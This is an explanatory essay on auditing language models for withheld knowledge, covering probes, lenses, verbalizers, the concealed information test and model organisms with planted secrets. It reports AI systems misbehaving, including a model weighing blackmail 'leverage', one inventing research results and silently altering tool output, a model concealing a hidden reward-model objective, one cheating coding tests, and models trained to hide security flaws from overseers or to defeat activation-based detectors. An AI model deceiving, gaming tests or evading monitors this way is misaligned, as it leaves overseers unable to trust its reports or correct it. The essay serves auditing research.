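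A rejected idea differs from both withheld knowledge and a passing association. In the blackmail scenario, Claude considered "leverage" as an option but rejected it, and nobody had asked it to list its options.

Another of the Anthropic experiments comes closer to withholding. An auditing program let Claude Opus 4.5 search for recent interpretability research and returned fabricated results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. As Claude read the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Claude's reply ignored the results and described research progress it had made up. Claude seems to have recognised the results as fake, and the user would have wanted to know. But this is one conversation, and we can't tell from the lens words why Claude didn't mention its suspicion. Repeating the test with different false results, and with a direct question about whether they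 looked genuine, would show whether Claude was disposed to keep quiet.

### What a claim of intent would need

A model can tend to leave something out without doing so for any purpose. Training that rewards refusals on a topic may produce a habit of refusing, much as people learn not to mention salaries at dinner. A model withholds a fact intentionally when it leaves the fact out because of what would happen if it stated it.

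Researchers can test this by changing the consequences while keeping the question and the model's knowledge the same. They could give a model a chemistry exam and tell it in one condition that a high score will lead to retraining, and in another that nobody will use the score. With s as the share of answers that are correct:

effect of the consequence = s(no consequence) − s(retraining)

A large difference would suggest that the model responds to the threat of retraining, provided that an equally long but irrelevant announcement has no such effect. If the model's activations represent the threat before it answers, and removing that representation restores the correct answers, the threat probably contributed to the wrong ones.

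Finding suspicious words is a poor substitute for this experiment. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value and didn't mention the change. The lens showed "hiding" as Claude called the tool, but the wrong output hadn't come back yet, so there was nothing to hide. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the instructions, which described tool calls as private.

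### Eliciting latent knowledge

It is harder to tell whether a model is reporting what it knows when the people asking don't know the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores this problem with a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes a camera's view of the vault and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe.

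Some plans would tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that the camera will stop showing what is in the room. People watching the video can't learn this from the video alone.

The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it only on cases they understand well enough to label. Let x be the video and the planned actions, z the predictor's internal state, and q the question. Two very different reporters fit the labels:

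direct translator: answer = T(q, z), what the predictor's state implies

human simulator: answer = H(q, x), what a person who saw x would believe

When people judge every training case correctly, the honest reporter (T) and the human simulator (H) give the same answers and have the same training loss. Their answers differ only when a plan fools the people watching, which is when an honest reporter is needed. If the labels contain mistakes, training favours H because it reproduces them.

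The translator may also be harder to learn, because the predictor might store what is at each point in space, while a person thinks in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator would then have to convert one description into the other.

Several people proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's state or are hard to predict, since a human simulator would ignore that state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the state as a source of random numbers to choose among versions of events that fit the video. Its answers then depend on the predictor's state without conveying anything the predictor knows.

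The verbalizers that answer questions about activations have the same problem, because researchers train them on questions whose answers the researchers can check. When Li and colleagues shuffled the details in their invented biographies, their verbalizer behaved more like a human simulator than a direct translator, mostly giving the stereotypical answer instead of the fact the target model had learned.

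Eliciting latent knowledge is a broader problem than detecting withholding. The predictor is not disposed to withhold what it knows about the thief, because it only produces video. The human simulator gives a false answer because that answer fits its training, and it may never have used the predictor's knowledge.

### Ranking an answer without producing it

Some evidence that models know more than they say comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They compare a model's answers in pairs, one correct and one incorrect, and ask how often a score ranks the correct one higher. For a question q and a scoring method S:

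K(q; S) = number of pairs in which S(correct) > S(incorrect) / total number of pairs

A score is external if it uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, and internal if it can use activations. The model has hidden knowledge, in this sense, if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external one.

The researchers tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, had another model mark them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions. The external scores were the model's probability of producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and its probability of answering "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

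In one example, Gemma 2 9B had to name the company that produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. Pairing each of the two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong answers gives eight pairs. The probability of producing the answer ranked three of the pairs correctly, asking for "True" ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

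Across the three models, the internal score exceeded the best external one by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, and nothing in their experiment suggests that the model is disposed to hide the answer. Their test gives the model the answer and uses a probe to check whether its activations mark it as correct. Recognising "Volvo Buses" as the maker of a bus is easier than recalling the name. The probe also had an advantage over the external scores because it learned from labelled answers to the same four kinds of question, whereas the external scores had no such training.

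Sometimes the knowledge missing from a model's answer is already in its output probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, which might look like evidence that the model was withholding the answer.

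The researchers then looked at the difference between the output scores:

m = score("YES") − score("NO")

The model says "YES" whenever the score m is above zero, and m was above zero for every conclusion, valid or not. But m was usually higher for valid conclusions (AUC 0.887), so moving the cut-off from zero to a better value raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without any access to the activations. Showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect, mostly because it shifted the scores back towards zero. Some of the probe's success came from how plausible each conclusion sounded, since the probe still reached 0.817 when the researchers left out the premises.

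A misplaced cut-off can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the answers, which moving a cut-off doesn't change. But Villuri and colleagues show why a probe that beats a model's stated answer is weak evidence that the model is hiding knowledge. Their model was badly calibrated on their task, and a researcher who compared only the probe and the word "YES" would have missed the poor calibration.

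### The argument from reading to withholding

The hope of catching a model that withholds knowledge by reading its activations rests on an argument with three premises:

1. A model must represent whatever it uses.
2. Researchers can read whatever it represents.
3. If they can read something that the model doesn't say, the model is withholding it.

A model plausibly has to represent knowledge in its activations while using it, but knowledge it isn't using can stay dormant in the weights until a question calls for it. A model that can explain how to make a toxin doesn't need to activate that knowledge while writing a poem, so finding no sign of it in the activations then doesn't show that the model lacks it. Researchers have to read the activations while the model is processing a question that calls for the fact. Even then, training may have taught the model to refuse as soon as it detects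 the topic. If it refuses without activating the fact, it is withholding knowledge that no reading of its activations could find.

Researchers can't read everything a model represents. Claude broke its lines at the right width even though the lens showed no numbers, and at some positions the lens returns words that nobody can interpret.

Even a clear list of words doesn't show what the model represents as true. If the lens shows "kettle", "twelve" and "paid", the model may represent that the shop paid £12, or only that the customer thinks it did.

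The last premise is false for every primed concept. "Whale" appeared in the lens after Claude read "shark", much as people recognise "butter" more easily after "bread", but Claude was not withholding anything about whales. A model holds many readable concepts at each position but writes only one token at a time, so it will leave most of what a researcher can read unsaid, whether or not it is disposed to withhold knowledge. A better premise would require that the model recognises the answer to the question asked, gives a different one, and gives the right one once some reason for withholding it is removed.

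### The concealed information test

Psychologists have tested for decades whether people recognise a fact they won't admit to knowing. In the concealed information test, an examiner asks multiple-choice questions about a crime and measures the suspect's bodily responses to each option. *It's a match!?* gives the example of a bank robber whose companion waits outside in a car. The examiner asks whether the robber fled by train, bike, taxi, car or bus. The robber should respond more strongly to "car", while an innocent person who doesn't know the details should respond about equally to all five.

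A single strong response to "car" could be chance. If each question has m equally plausible options, the probability that an ignorant person responds most strongly to the right one on all k questions is:

P = (1/m)^k

With five options per question, the chance is 1 in 25 for two questions and 1 in 15,625 for six. This protection for innocent suspects is the test's main advantage over the ordinary lie-detector test, in which the examiner asks "Did you do it?" and an honest but frightened suspect may respond as strongly as a guilty one.

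In 1959, David Lykken had some volunteers commit mock crimes and measured changes in how well their skin conducted electricity. He identified 88% of the guilty and wrongly accused none of the innocent, according to Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*. *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* reports that a later analysis of many studies found an average hit rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. In two studies of real Israeli police cases, false alarms were similarly rare, at 2% and 5%, but the tests missed 42% and 20% of the guilty. Examiners in those cases asked each suspect only two or so questions and had just given them another lie-detector test, which may have dulled the suspects' responses.

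The test can wrongly implicate an innocent suspect who has read about the getaway car in a newspaper, because that person recognises "car" too. In two experiments, researchers who gave the test immediately after the mock crime couldn't tell informed innocents from the guilty. After a delay they could to some extent, because the innocents had forgotten more. Some researchers changed the questions to ask what the suspect did instead of what happened, but one study still found a false-alarm rate of 50% among informed innocents, and another found no benefit. Ben-Shakhar concludes that examiners shouldn't use the test when the details have leaked.

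A language model is often like an innocent suspect who has read about the crime in a newspaper. Its training data contain many public facts, and its prompt may contain the detail the auditor is looking for. Recognition shows that the model has the information but not how the model will use it. The simplest precaution is to ask before testing for recognition. Examiners can show suspects the questions in advance, so that an innocent person can say "I read that it was a car". Someone who says so is not concealing that knowledge.

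### The same test inside a model

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, applied the method to activations. For multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, Dingeto took the activation x at the last token of each option and averaged the difference between the correct option and the wrong ones:

w = average of (x_correct − mean of x_wrong)

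On a new question, each option j gets the score r_j = x_j · w, and the highest score marks the option that the model seems to recognise. A detector then compares this option with the one the model chose:

D = max_j r_j − r_chosen

If the model chooses the option it recognises, D is zero. If it recognises one option strongly and chooses another, D is large.

Dingeto told eight models to contradict what they knew. The method found the correct option 70–87% of the time, compared with 28–40% on questions the models couldn't answer. It reached 93% on a model that other researchers had trained to answer badly unless the prompt contained a password.

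The result was different after unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge. In Gemma 2 9B, recognition of the correct answers fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer. This helps developers check whether dangerous knowledge is still accessible. But developers can't tell from a low score alone whether training removed a fact or the model never had it, and other studies have recovered some "unlearned" knowledge with a little further training.

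A high D doesn't by itself show that a model is hiding something. The same version of Gemma recognised the right answer but gave a wrong one in both Dingeto's experiments and the Volvo bus example in *Inside-Out*. Dingeto could call the wrong answers concealment because Gemma was following an instruction to give them. In the Volvo example, Gemma apparently failed to retrieve a name.

A right answer under a different prompt is some evidence that the model was withholding it, but it isn't decisive. A password unlocks the answers of a model trained to hide them, but four worked examples also brought out answers from a badly calibrated model that wasn't hiding them. Withholding is the more likely explanation if the model answers correctly only with the password and worked examples make no difference.

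A model can be trained to defeat the test, much as suspects can learn to control their responses. Dingeto trained a model to keep its knowledge, answer wrongly, and suppress the signal the test measures. Its recognition score then fell to the level of questions it couldn't answer, so a low score doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge if it may have been trained this way.

### Why most flags can be wrong

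Withholding is probably rare in ordinary use, so here too false alarms matter more than misses. Suppose that a model withholds something in 1% of its answers, and a detector flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 answers:

| | Withholding | Not withholding |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flagged answers | 80 | 990 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 flags are right, or about 7%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% leaves 99 false flags, so about 45% of all flags are then right.

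These rates aren't too pessimistic. Dingeto's best result, an AUC of 0.929 on the password-locked model, came from combining the activations with clues in the output. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of the hidden answers would also mean wrongly flagging about 11% of the questions whose answers the model didn't know.

A flag is also more likely to be right when the answers tested are more likely to be withheld. In the laboratory, the concealed information test flags 83% of guilty people and 4% of innocent people. At those rates, a flag would be right 17% of the time if 1% of the people tested were guilty, but 95% of the time if half were. Police give the test to suspects, and an auditor could likewise start with questions to which a model gives different answers in different settings. If that raised the share of withheld answers to 20%, flags from the original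 detector would be right 67% of the time.

### Controls that remove false flags

A second detector is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. A word in the prompt can mislead a probe, a lens and a verbalizer at once. It is better to identify the causes of false positives and choose a control for each.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of the 990 false flags come from concepts the prompt would bring up in any model. Another 250 come from words this model holds on almost every prompt, and 141 come from concepts specific to this model and prompt that don't affect the answer. Removing these leaves 99, the 1% in the calculation above.

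An auditor can run a comparison model on the same prompt to rule out concepts that come from the prompt, such as "bribe" when the word is in an email. Ideally, the auditor would have two comparison models, one that lacks the fact and one that knows it and states it freely. The first helps show whether the audited model knows the fact, and the second shows what knowledge looks like without concealment. Many auditors will have only an earlier version of the same model, which may withhold the same fact. The two models could then look alike, leading the auditor to clear a model that is withholding something.

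Testing a model on unrelated prompts shows which words it holds whatever the question. For example, the lens often shows "assistant", "chat" and "bot" as a model begins its reply, so those words aren't evidence about a particular answer. But a secret objective trained into a model might also show up on every prompt, so before discarding a persistent word, auditors should check whether the comparison model holds it too.

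Researchers can test whether a concept affects a model's answer by changing the model's activations. Dingeto added the recognition direction w to the activations at a wrong option, and Gemma then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions of the same size. Adding the direction for outputting the option's letter had no effect. Gemma can therefore use the recognition signal when it answers, but a separate test that removed the direction did not establish that Gemma needs it.

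To test for withholding, researchers would have to intervene on whatever might be keeping the model silent. In the shop example, they could remove the chatbot's representation of "confidential" and ask again what the kettle cost. If it now said £12, and removing an unrelated concept of the same strength left it silent, they would have good evidence that it had known the price and held it back. They could also replace its representation of "twelve" with "fifteen" and see whether the price it gave changed to £15.

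Each control may also clear some answers that do withhold something. If the controls removed 20 of the 80 correct flags along with the 891 false ones, about 38% of the remaining flags would be right, compared with 45% if they removed no correct flags. That is still about five times the detector's rate without the controls.

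## Tests on models with known secrets

An auditor who suspects an ordinary model of withholding something usually can't check whether the suspicion is correct. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw or secret, and count how often a method finds it. They also need controls, because it may be possible to guess the flaw or secret from what the model says.

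### A model that hints at a word

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a version of the party game Taboo. Each copy learned to give hints about one common noun, such as "smile", without saying it. The training conversations contained only hints, wrong guesses and requests for more hints. The secret word never appeared in these conversations or in the prompt, so each copy had to infer its word from the hints it was learning to give.

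The researchers then sent each model ten prompts. For the logit lens, they averaged each word's probability over the model's reply at one layer, excluded any word the model had written, and took the remaining words with the highest averages as guesses. For the sparse autoencoder, they took the features most active during the reply.

| Method | Secrets found at least once in ten tries | Successful tries |
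|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 2% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

Reading the activations worked much better than asking the model, but reading the hints worked even better. The researchers also chose the layer because it often showed the secret word, so the results may overstate how well both activation methods work.

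These models are certainly withholding a word, but the figures don't show that the lens detected what they were withholding. If a model hints at something people do in photographs, anyone who reads the hint would likely predict "smile", and the lens may have picked up that prediction. Applying the lens to the original Gemma while it reads the same hints would help rule this out.

### Three kinds of secret

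In a larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared the trained models with the originals and added two other kinds of secret.

| Secret | Where the model gets it | What the auditor knows | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word: "gold", "moon" or "flag" | Inferred from hints in training | The model has a secret word | One |
| An instruction, such as to reply in the style of a telegram | The prompt, in an encoding called Base64 | The model follows an encoded instruction | Five, of which the best counts |
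| The user's gender | Inferred from training answers that fit only one gender | The model knows the user's gender | One, from two options |

For the third secret, the researchers trained one model to treat its user as a woman and another to treat its user as a man. When a user asked how much iron they needed, for example, the training answer was 18 mg a day for the first model and 8 mg for the second. Both models also learned to deny knowing the user's gender. Before testing any method, the researchers checked that each trained model used its secret about as well as the original model did with the secret written in its prompt.

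The auditor was a smaller model, since people may one day have to check models more capable than any overseer they trust. It saw one exchange with the secret-keeping model, with or without a list of words or features from that model's activations. Some exchanges contained ordinary requests, such as one for a hint, and others contained direct demands for the secret.

On ordinary prompts, the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder helped the auditor in most settings. The same kinds of readings from the original model did not help, and sometimes misled the auditor, except with the encoded instruction. They helped a little there because the original Llama model can already decode some Base64. The hints alone therefore probably don't explain what the tools found in the trained models.

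The gender models provide another good control because they have opposite secrets. Asking "What's my gender?" could bring up "male" and "female" in any model, so finding one of those words in a single model is weak evidence. A method that only picks up words from the question should do no better than chance across the two models. One of the simpler activation methods sometimes returned words for both genders, which confused the auditor.

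When the prompts demanded the secret, the best methods used only text. They had the model continue a text someone else had begun instead of answering a question. These methods revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. They were less successful with the secret word, where the activation methods did better, because training had strongly suppressed the English word itself. Variants that avoided the suppressed word did notably better, and Cywiński and colleagues conclude that text-continuation methods perform best in all three settings. The activation methods still beat the auditor's unaided guesses every time. Adding random noise to the activations, or showing the model many examples of assistants giving secrets away, helped little.

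Text-only methods also need controls. A model that has to complete a sentence about its secret will produce some word, just as Claude produced "elephant" when researchers started its answer about an injected thought. The model's answer is evidence of a secret only if the original model doesn't give the same answer.

### Refusing without recalling

The activation methods did worse on direct demands for the secret, partly because a model can refuse to name it without representing it in its activations. Cywiński and colleagues found the secret in the activations in only a fraction of these exchanges.

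An auditor can avoid this by asking an indirect question, which the model can answer only by using what it knows. Asking what to wear to a wedding should make the model draw on the user's gender, and asking for a hint should make it draw on the secret word. But the answer may then give the secret away, in which case the tools add nothing. A better question makes the model use the secret without revealing much in the reply, such as a request for a word unrelated to the secret one. If the model replies "trombone", a reader learns little, but the model had to use the secret word to choose an unrelated one.

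Choosing questions that suit the activation tools would make a comparison between methods unfair unless the text-only methods got the same questions. This isn't a concern in a real audit, where the auditor can ask anything.

A later experiment supports the idea that the question matters. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". Some versions readily gave hints, while stricter ones refused attempts to extract the word. The researchers gave the models' activations to an activation oracle, the kind of verbalizer that answers questions. It named the exact word 93% of the time when the more helpful models were giving hints. With the strict models, it did best when they were giving a hint or when the prompt told them to think about the word. A version of the logit lens that compares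 each trained model with the original had more trouble with refusals and unrelated requests, and for some strict models it did little better than chance.

A probe, however, identified the secret word almost perfectly in every situation, even when the request had nothing to do with it. The probe was trained and tested on examples from the same models, so it could have learned to recognise each model by any trace the model's training had left. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model was representing "leaf" while it answered. Testing the probe on a model that was left out of its training but hid the same word would show whether it was detecting the concept.

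Bersia and Gaintseva also found a serious weakness in the oracle. They expected that training an oracle on the activations of a model hiding "leaf" would make it better at finding "leaf" in that model. For the helpful models trained purely on the game, it did the opposite:

| Activations used to train the oracle | Secret word named exactly |
|---|---|
| From the original model | 94% |
| From a model hiding a different word | 71% |
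| From a model hiding the same word | 35% |

A probe could still find the secret word in the oracle's own activations, so the information wasn't lost. The oracle plausibly learned to leave "leaf" out of its answers because "leaf" was present whatever the training question was. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" rarely named "leaf" but could still name "moon". An auditor who trains a verbalizer on the model under suspicion could therefore teach the verbalizer to omit the secret the auditor is looking for.

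### What the auditor already knows

Auditors in these experiments know that there is a secret and what kind it is. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes tests on the same three kinds of secret. The researchers asked the oracle "What is the secret word in this text?" and, for the user's gender, told it to answer only "Male" or "Female". These questions are reasonable for comparing methods, but answering them is much easier than finding out whether a model has a secret at all. To measure false alarms, researchers would have to ask the same questions about a model with no secret.

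Methods that start with less information tend to find only part of the answer. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for words whose scores differ between a trained model and the original model. For the model hiding "smile", it found words including "selfies", "photographers" and "emojis". These words are related to the secret and result from the training that instilled it, but an auditor could easily conclude from them that the secret was "photograph".

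*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on larger Taboo models, based on Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. For all of these models, the descriptions of the activations contained phrases about the game, such as "secret word", "guessing game" or "hint", mostly near the start of the prompt. The signal was much weaker in Gemma 3 12B. These phrases are evidence that the model has learned to keep a secret, but they don't identify the secret. An auditor would need both kinds of evidence, because "secret word" and "selfies" together are more informative than either alone.

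*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* uses a swap to provide stronger evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash played a group of agents, some of which were secretly working together. In one scenario, an agent had to recover a hidden count from another agent's message, and the Jacobian lens showed the count just before the agent began its reply. When the researchers swapped the relevant J-lens components, the agent decoded a different range for the count. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect, so the agent was using what the lens had found.

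### Censored models

Some models already avoid certain facts, so researchers don't need to plant secrets in them. Chinese companies train models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 to censor topics like the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. When users ask about these topics, the models often refuse or give false answers, but they sometimes answer correctly.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, turned this into a test. They had another model write 960 questions on 12 topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 of these to tune their methods and the other 90 for the test. For an answer key, they collected more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1 mini's answers, since that model is uncensored, and had a different model check them.

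Across ten ordinary answers to each question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed 26% of the facts. After the researchers trained it on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it revealed 73%. Those examples contained nothing about the censored topics, so they couldn't have taught the model the facts. Showing the models truthful answers to other questions also helped, as did having them continue plain text instead of replying as an assistant. Both text-only methods worked on three much more capable models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. No method eliminated false answers.

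A large increase after honesty training suggests that a model was withholding facts, but it might instead have learned to write longer answers, which mention more facts. Examples of ordinary conversation, with no special emphasis on truth, also made the models more honest, so some methods may work mainly by disrupting the censorship. Villuri and colleagues found that worked examples can also bring out answers from a model that is merely badly calibrated. Running the same methods on equally obscure questions that nobody censors would show how much of the increase is specific to the censored topics.

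The lie-detection results make ignorance a less likely explanation for the models' false answers. Casademunt and colleagues showed each censored model its own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. The models did almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini. But when they asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate, it reported an inaccuracy more often after true answers than after false ones. A model can therefore recognize false statements and still report unreliably on the accuracy of its own answers.

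They also trained probes on pairs of conversations in which the assistant made the same statement but had been instructed to be accurate in one and to give false information in the other. The probes also worked on the censored answers. They were nearly as accurate as the model's own judgement on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and fell somewhat further short of it on Qwen3-32B. The probes can help show that an answer is false, but they can't reveal the true answer. A sparse autoencoder might have revealed it, but most of its features only reflected words already in the text.

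This is some of the better evidence of withholding by models that were not trained for an experiment. The models have the facts, they are asked for them, and censorship is a known reason for leaving them out. But most of that evidence comes from what the models write when conditions change, and nobody read the withheld facts directly from the activations.

### Signatures that persist across prompts

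An auditor may not know which question would bring up a secret, so a secret that left a trace on every prompt would be easier to find. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes two models whose secrets seem to leave such a trace.

Samuel Marks and colleagues built the first such model in 2025, giving it a hidden objective. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. Marks's team trained their model to believe that reward models have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it to give answers that reward models would score highly, while concealing this aim from users.

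Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens as this model began its replies. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" They also appeared when the user asked the model about itself, and most often with requests such as one for a banana bread recipe, where the model could add chocolate. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a model without the hidden objective. The logit lens did not show either word in the trained model.

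The second model learned to cheat on coding tasks, for instance by getting code to pass its tests without solving the problem. Its developers first trained it on made-up documents describing such tricks, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and finally added safety training. Gurnee and colleagues compared checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from these three stages with a baseline that had none of this training. They used 40 ordinary coding prompts, half of which included a test the code had to pass. In one prompt without a test, the user wanted a function to check credit-card numbers.

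They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud" and "secretly" reached the top ten in the lens. The signal was strongest when they started the reply with "I":

| Checkpoint | Deception words on coding prompts |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Essentially none |
| After the made-up documents | Already substantial |
| After reinforcement learning on coding | Stronger |
| After safety training | Weaker, but still present |

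None of the checkpoints showed these words on prompts unrelated to coding. This fits the model's behaviour, since its remaining misconduct was also in coding tasks.

A signal that persists across unrelated prompts is better evidence than a single reading, because the prompts are unlikely to have caused it. Each extra prompt makes a coincidence less likely, as each extra question does in the concealed information test. A harmless tendency of the model could still produce the same word every time, but comparing the model with a baseline model accounts for the tendencies they share.

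Neither control rules out the possibility that the signal only reflects the text used in training. A model trained on many documents about reward models and their biases might associate those words with being an assistant, whatever its aims. This is a real possibility for the cheating model, because the deception words appeared after it was trained on the documents but before reinforcement learning had rewarded any cheating. The later changes count somewhat against this explanation, because the signal roughly followed what the model was learning to do, growing when training rewarded cheating and shrinking after safety training.

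Researchers could test this by training another model on documents that use the same vocabulary but describe an AI that recognises the tricks and refuses to use them. If "fraud" and "secretly" appeared just as often in that model, they would be weak evidence about the model's intentions. Researchers could also remove "reward" from the activations of the model with the hidden objective and ask it for a banana bread recipe. If this removed the chocolate from the recipe, and removing an unrelated word did not, the "reward" representation would be contributing to the behaviour.

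Even then, "reward" and "bias" would be only a clue to the secret. They don't reveal which biases the model believes in or that it is trying to please anyone. The researchers also knew what to look for, and an auditor who didn't might have overlooked the two words among many ordinary ones.

Fixed lists of words can also fail on other models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested them on a model whose replies could contain a marker that showed the right answer. The researchers tried to predict the marker from the Jacobian lens just before the reply began. Anthropic's list had a median AUC of 0.531 across four sets of prompts, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A longer list reached 0.717 but was still close to chance on one set. Anthropic's list agreed well with the natural-language autoencoder on Claude Opus 4.6, but that doesn't mean it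 works in general.

Some apparent successes don't involve a hidden concept. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained Mistral and Qwen models to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, among other odd objectives. The right feature ranked first in all six runs, but the researchers collected the activations from complete conversations, in which the models were already recommending the mousse.

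### Problems with trained secrets

A method that finds a planted secret may fail on one that develops naturally. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow task can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. Cywiński and colleagues tried to limit these traces in their secret-word and gender models by adding at least ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

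Adding unrelated training data may not make a secret harder to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data often made no difference to how easily an activation oracle could find the quirk. In other cases, it made the quirk easier or harder to find.

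How a model acquired its quirk mattered much more. On average, activation oracles identified the quirk 41% of the time in models that the researchers trained directly, but only 16% of the time in models that learned it by imitating those models' outputs. Quirks that the researchers built into a model's normal training were also among the hardest to find. Real secrets are more likely to develop in normal training, so the success rates on planted secrets are probably higher than they would be on real ones. The models had about a billion parameters and no reason to hide their quirks, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

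Training can also make a secret too hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 models with such quirks and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). They also describe models that had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" so thoroughly that they could no longer explain a decision. When an auditor learns nothing from questioning such a model, the cause is damage from training rather than secrecy.

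Some models used in these tests may not have the secret they are supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 models from a public collection called AuditBench for their documented hidden behaviours before using them. Only seven showed the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and differed clearly from an ordinary Qwen model. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, we can't tell whether the method failed or there was little to find.

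### Secrets longer than a word

A one-word secret is convenient for testing a lens that lists single words, but most things worth hiding take more than one word to express. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to withhold security flaws it had found in computer code. A weaker model acted as the overseer and could find the easy flaws but almost none of the hard ones. The stronger model learned to report the easy flaws and call code with hard ones secure.

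They argue that a fair test needs three properties:

- **Selectivity:** the model withholds only what the overseer would miss.
- **Robustness:** it keeps withholding when someone tries to bring the answer out.
- **Retention:** it still knows the answer.

The researchers checked retention by looking for the correct flaw in the model's private reasoning, which the overseer couldn't see. This guards against mistaking a lost ability for a hidden one. Selectivity also helps, because a model that reports easy flaws can clearly read code and describe what is wrong with it.

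This is closer to the worrying case than a guessing game is. The model holds a specific fact that the user has asked for, and its reasoning can state the fact even when its answer denies it. Finke and colleagues found it much harder to draw the answer out of their strongest model than out of earlier models. They tried prompts, random noise and further training, but not tools that read activations.

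A test of whether a model is withholding its knowledge of a flaw in code would need a control for association, because code that manages memory could bring up "leak" whether or not it has one. Researchers could give the model two versions of each program, one with the flaw and one with it repaired, and use a verbalizer to describe the model's activations without looking at its private reasoning. If the verbalizer described the flaw only in the faulty version while the model called both versions secure, it would have found something the model knew and held back. If it described the flaw in both, it would have found only an association with that kind of code.
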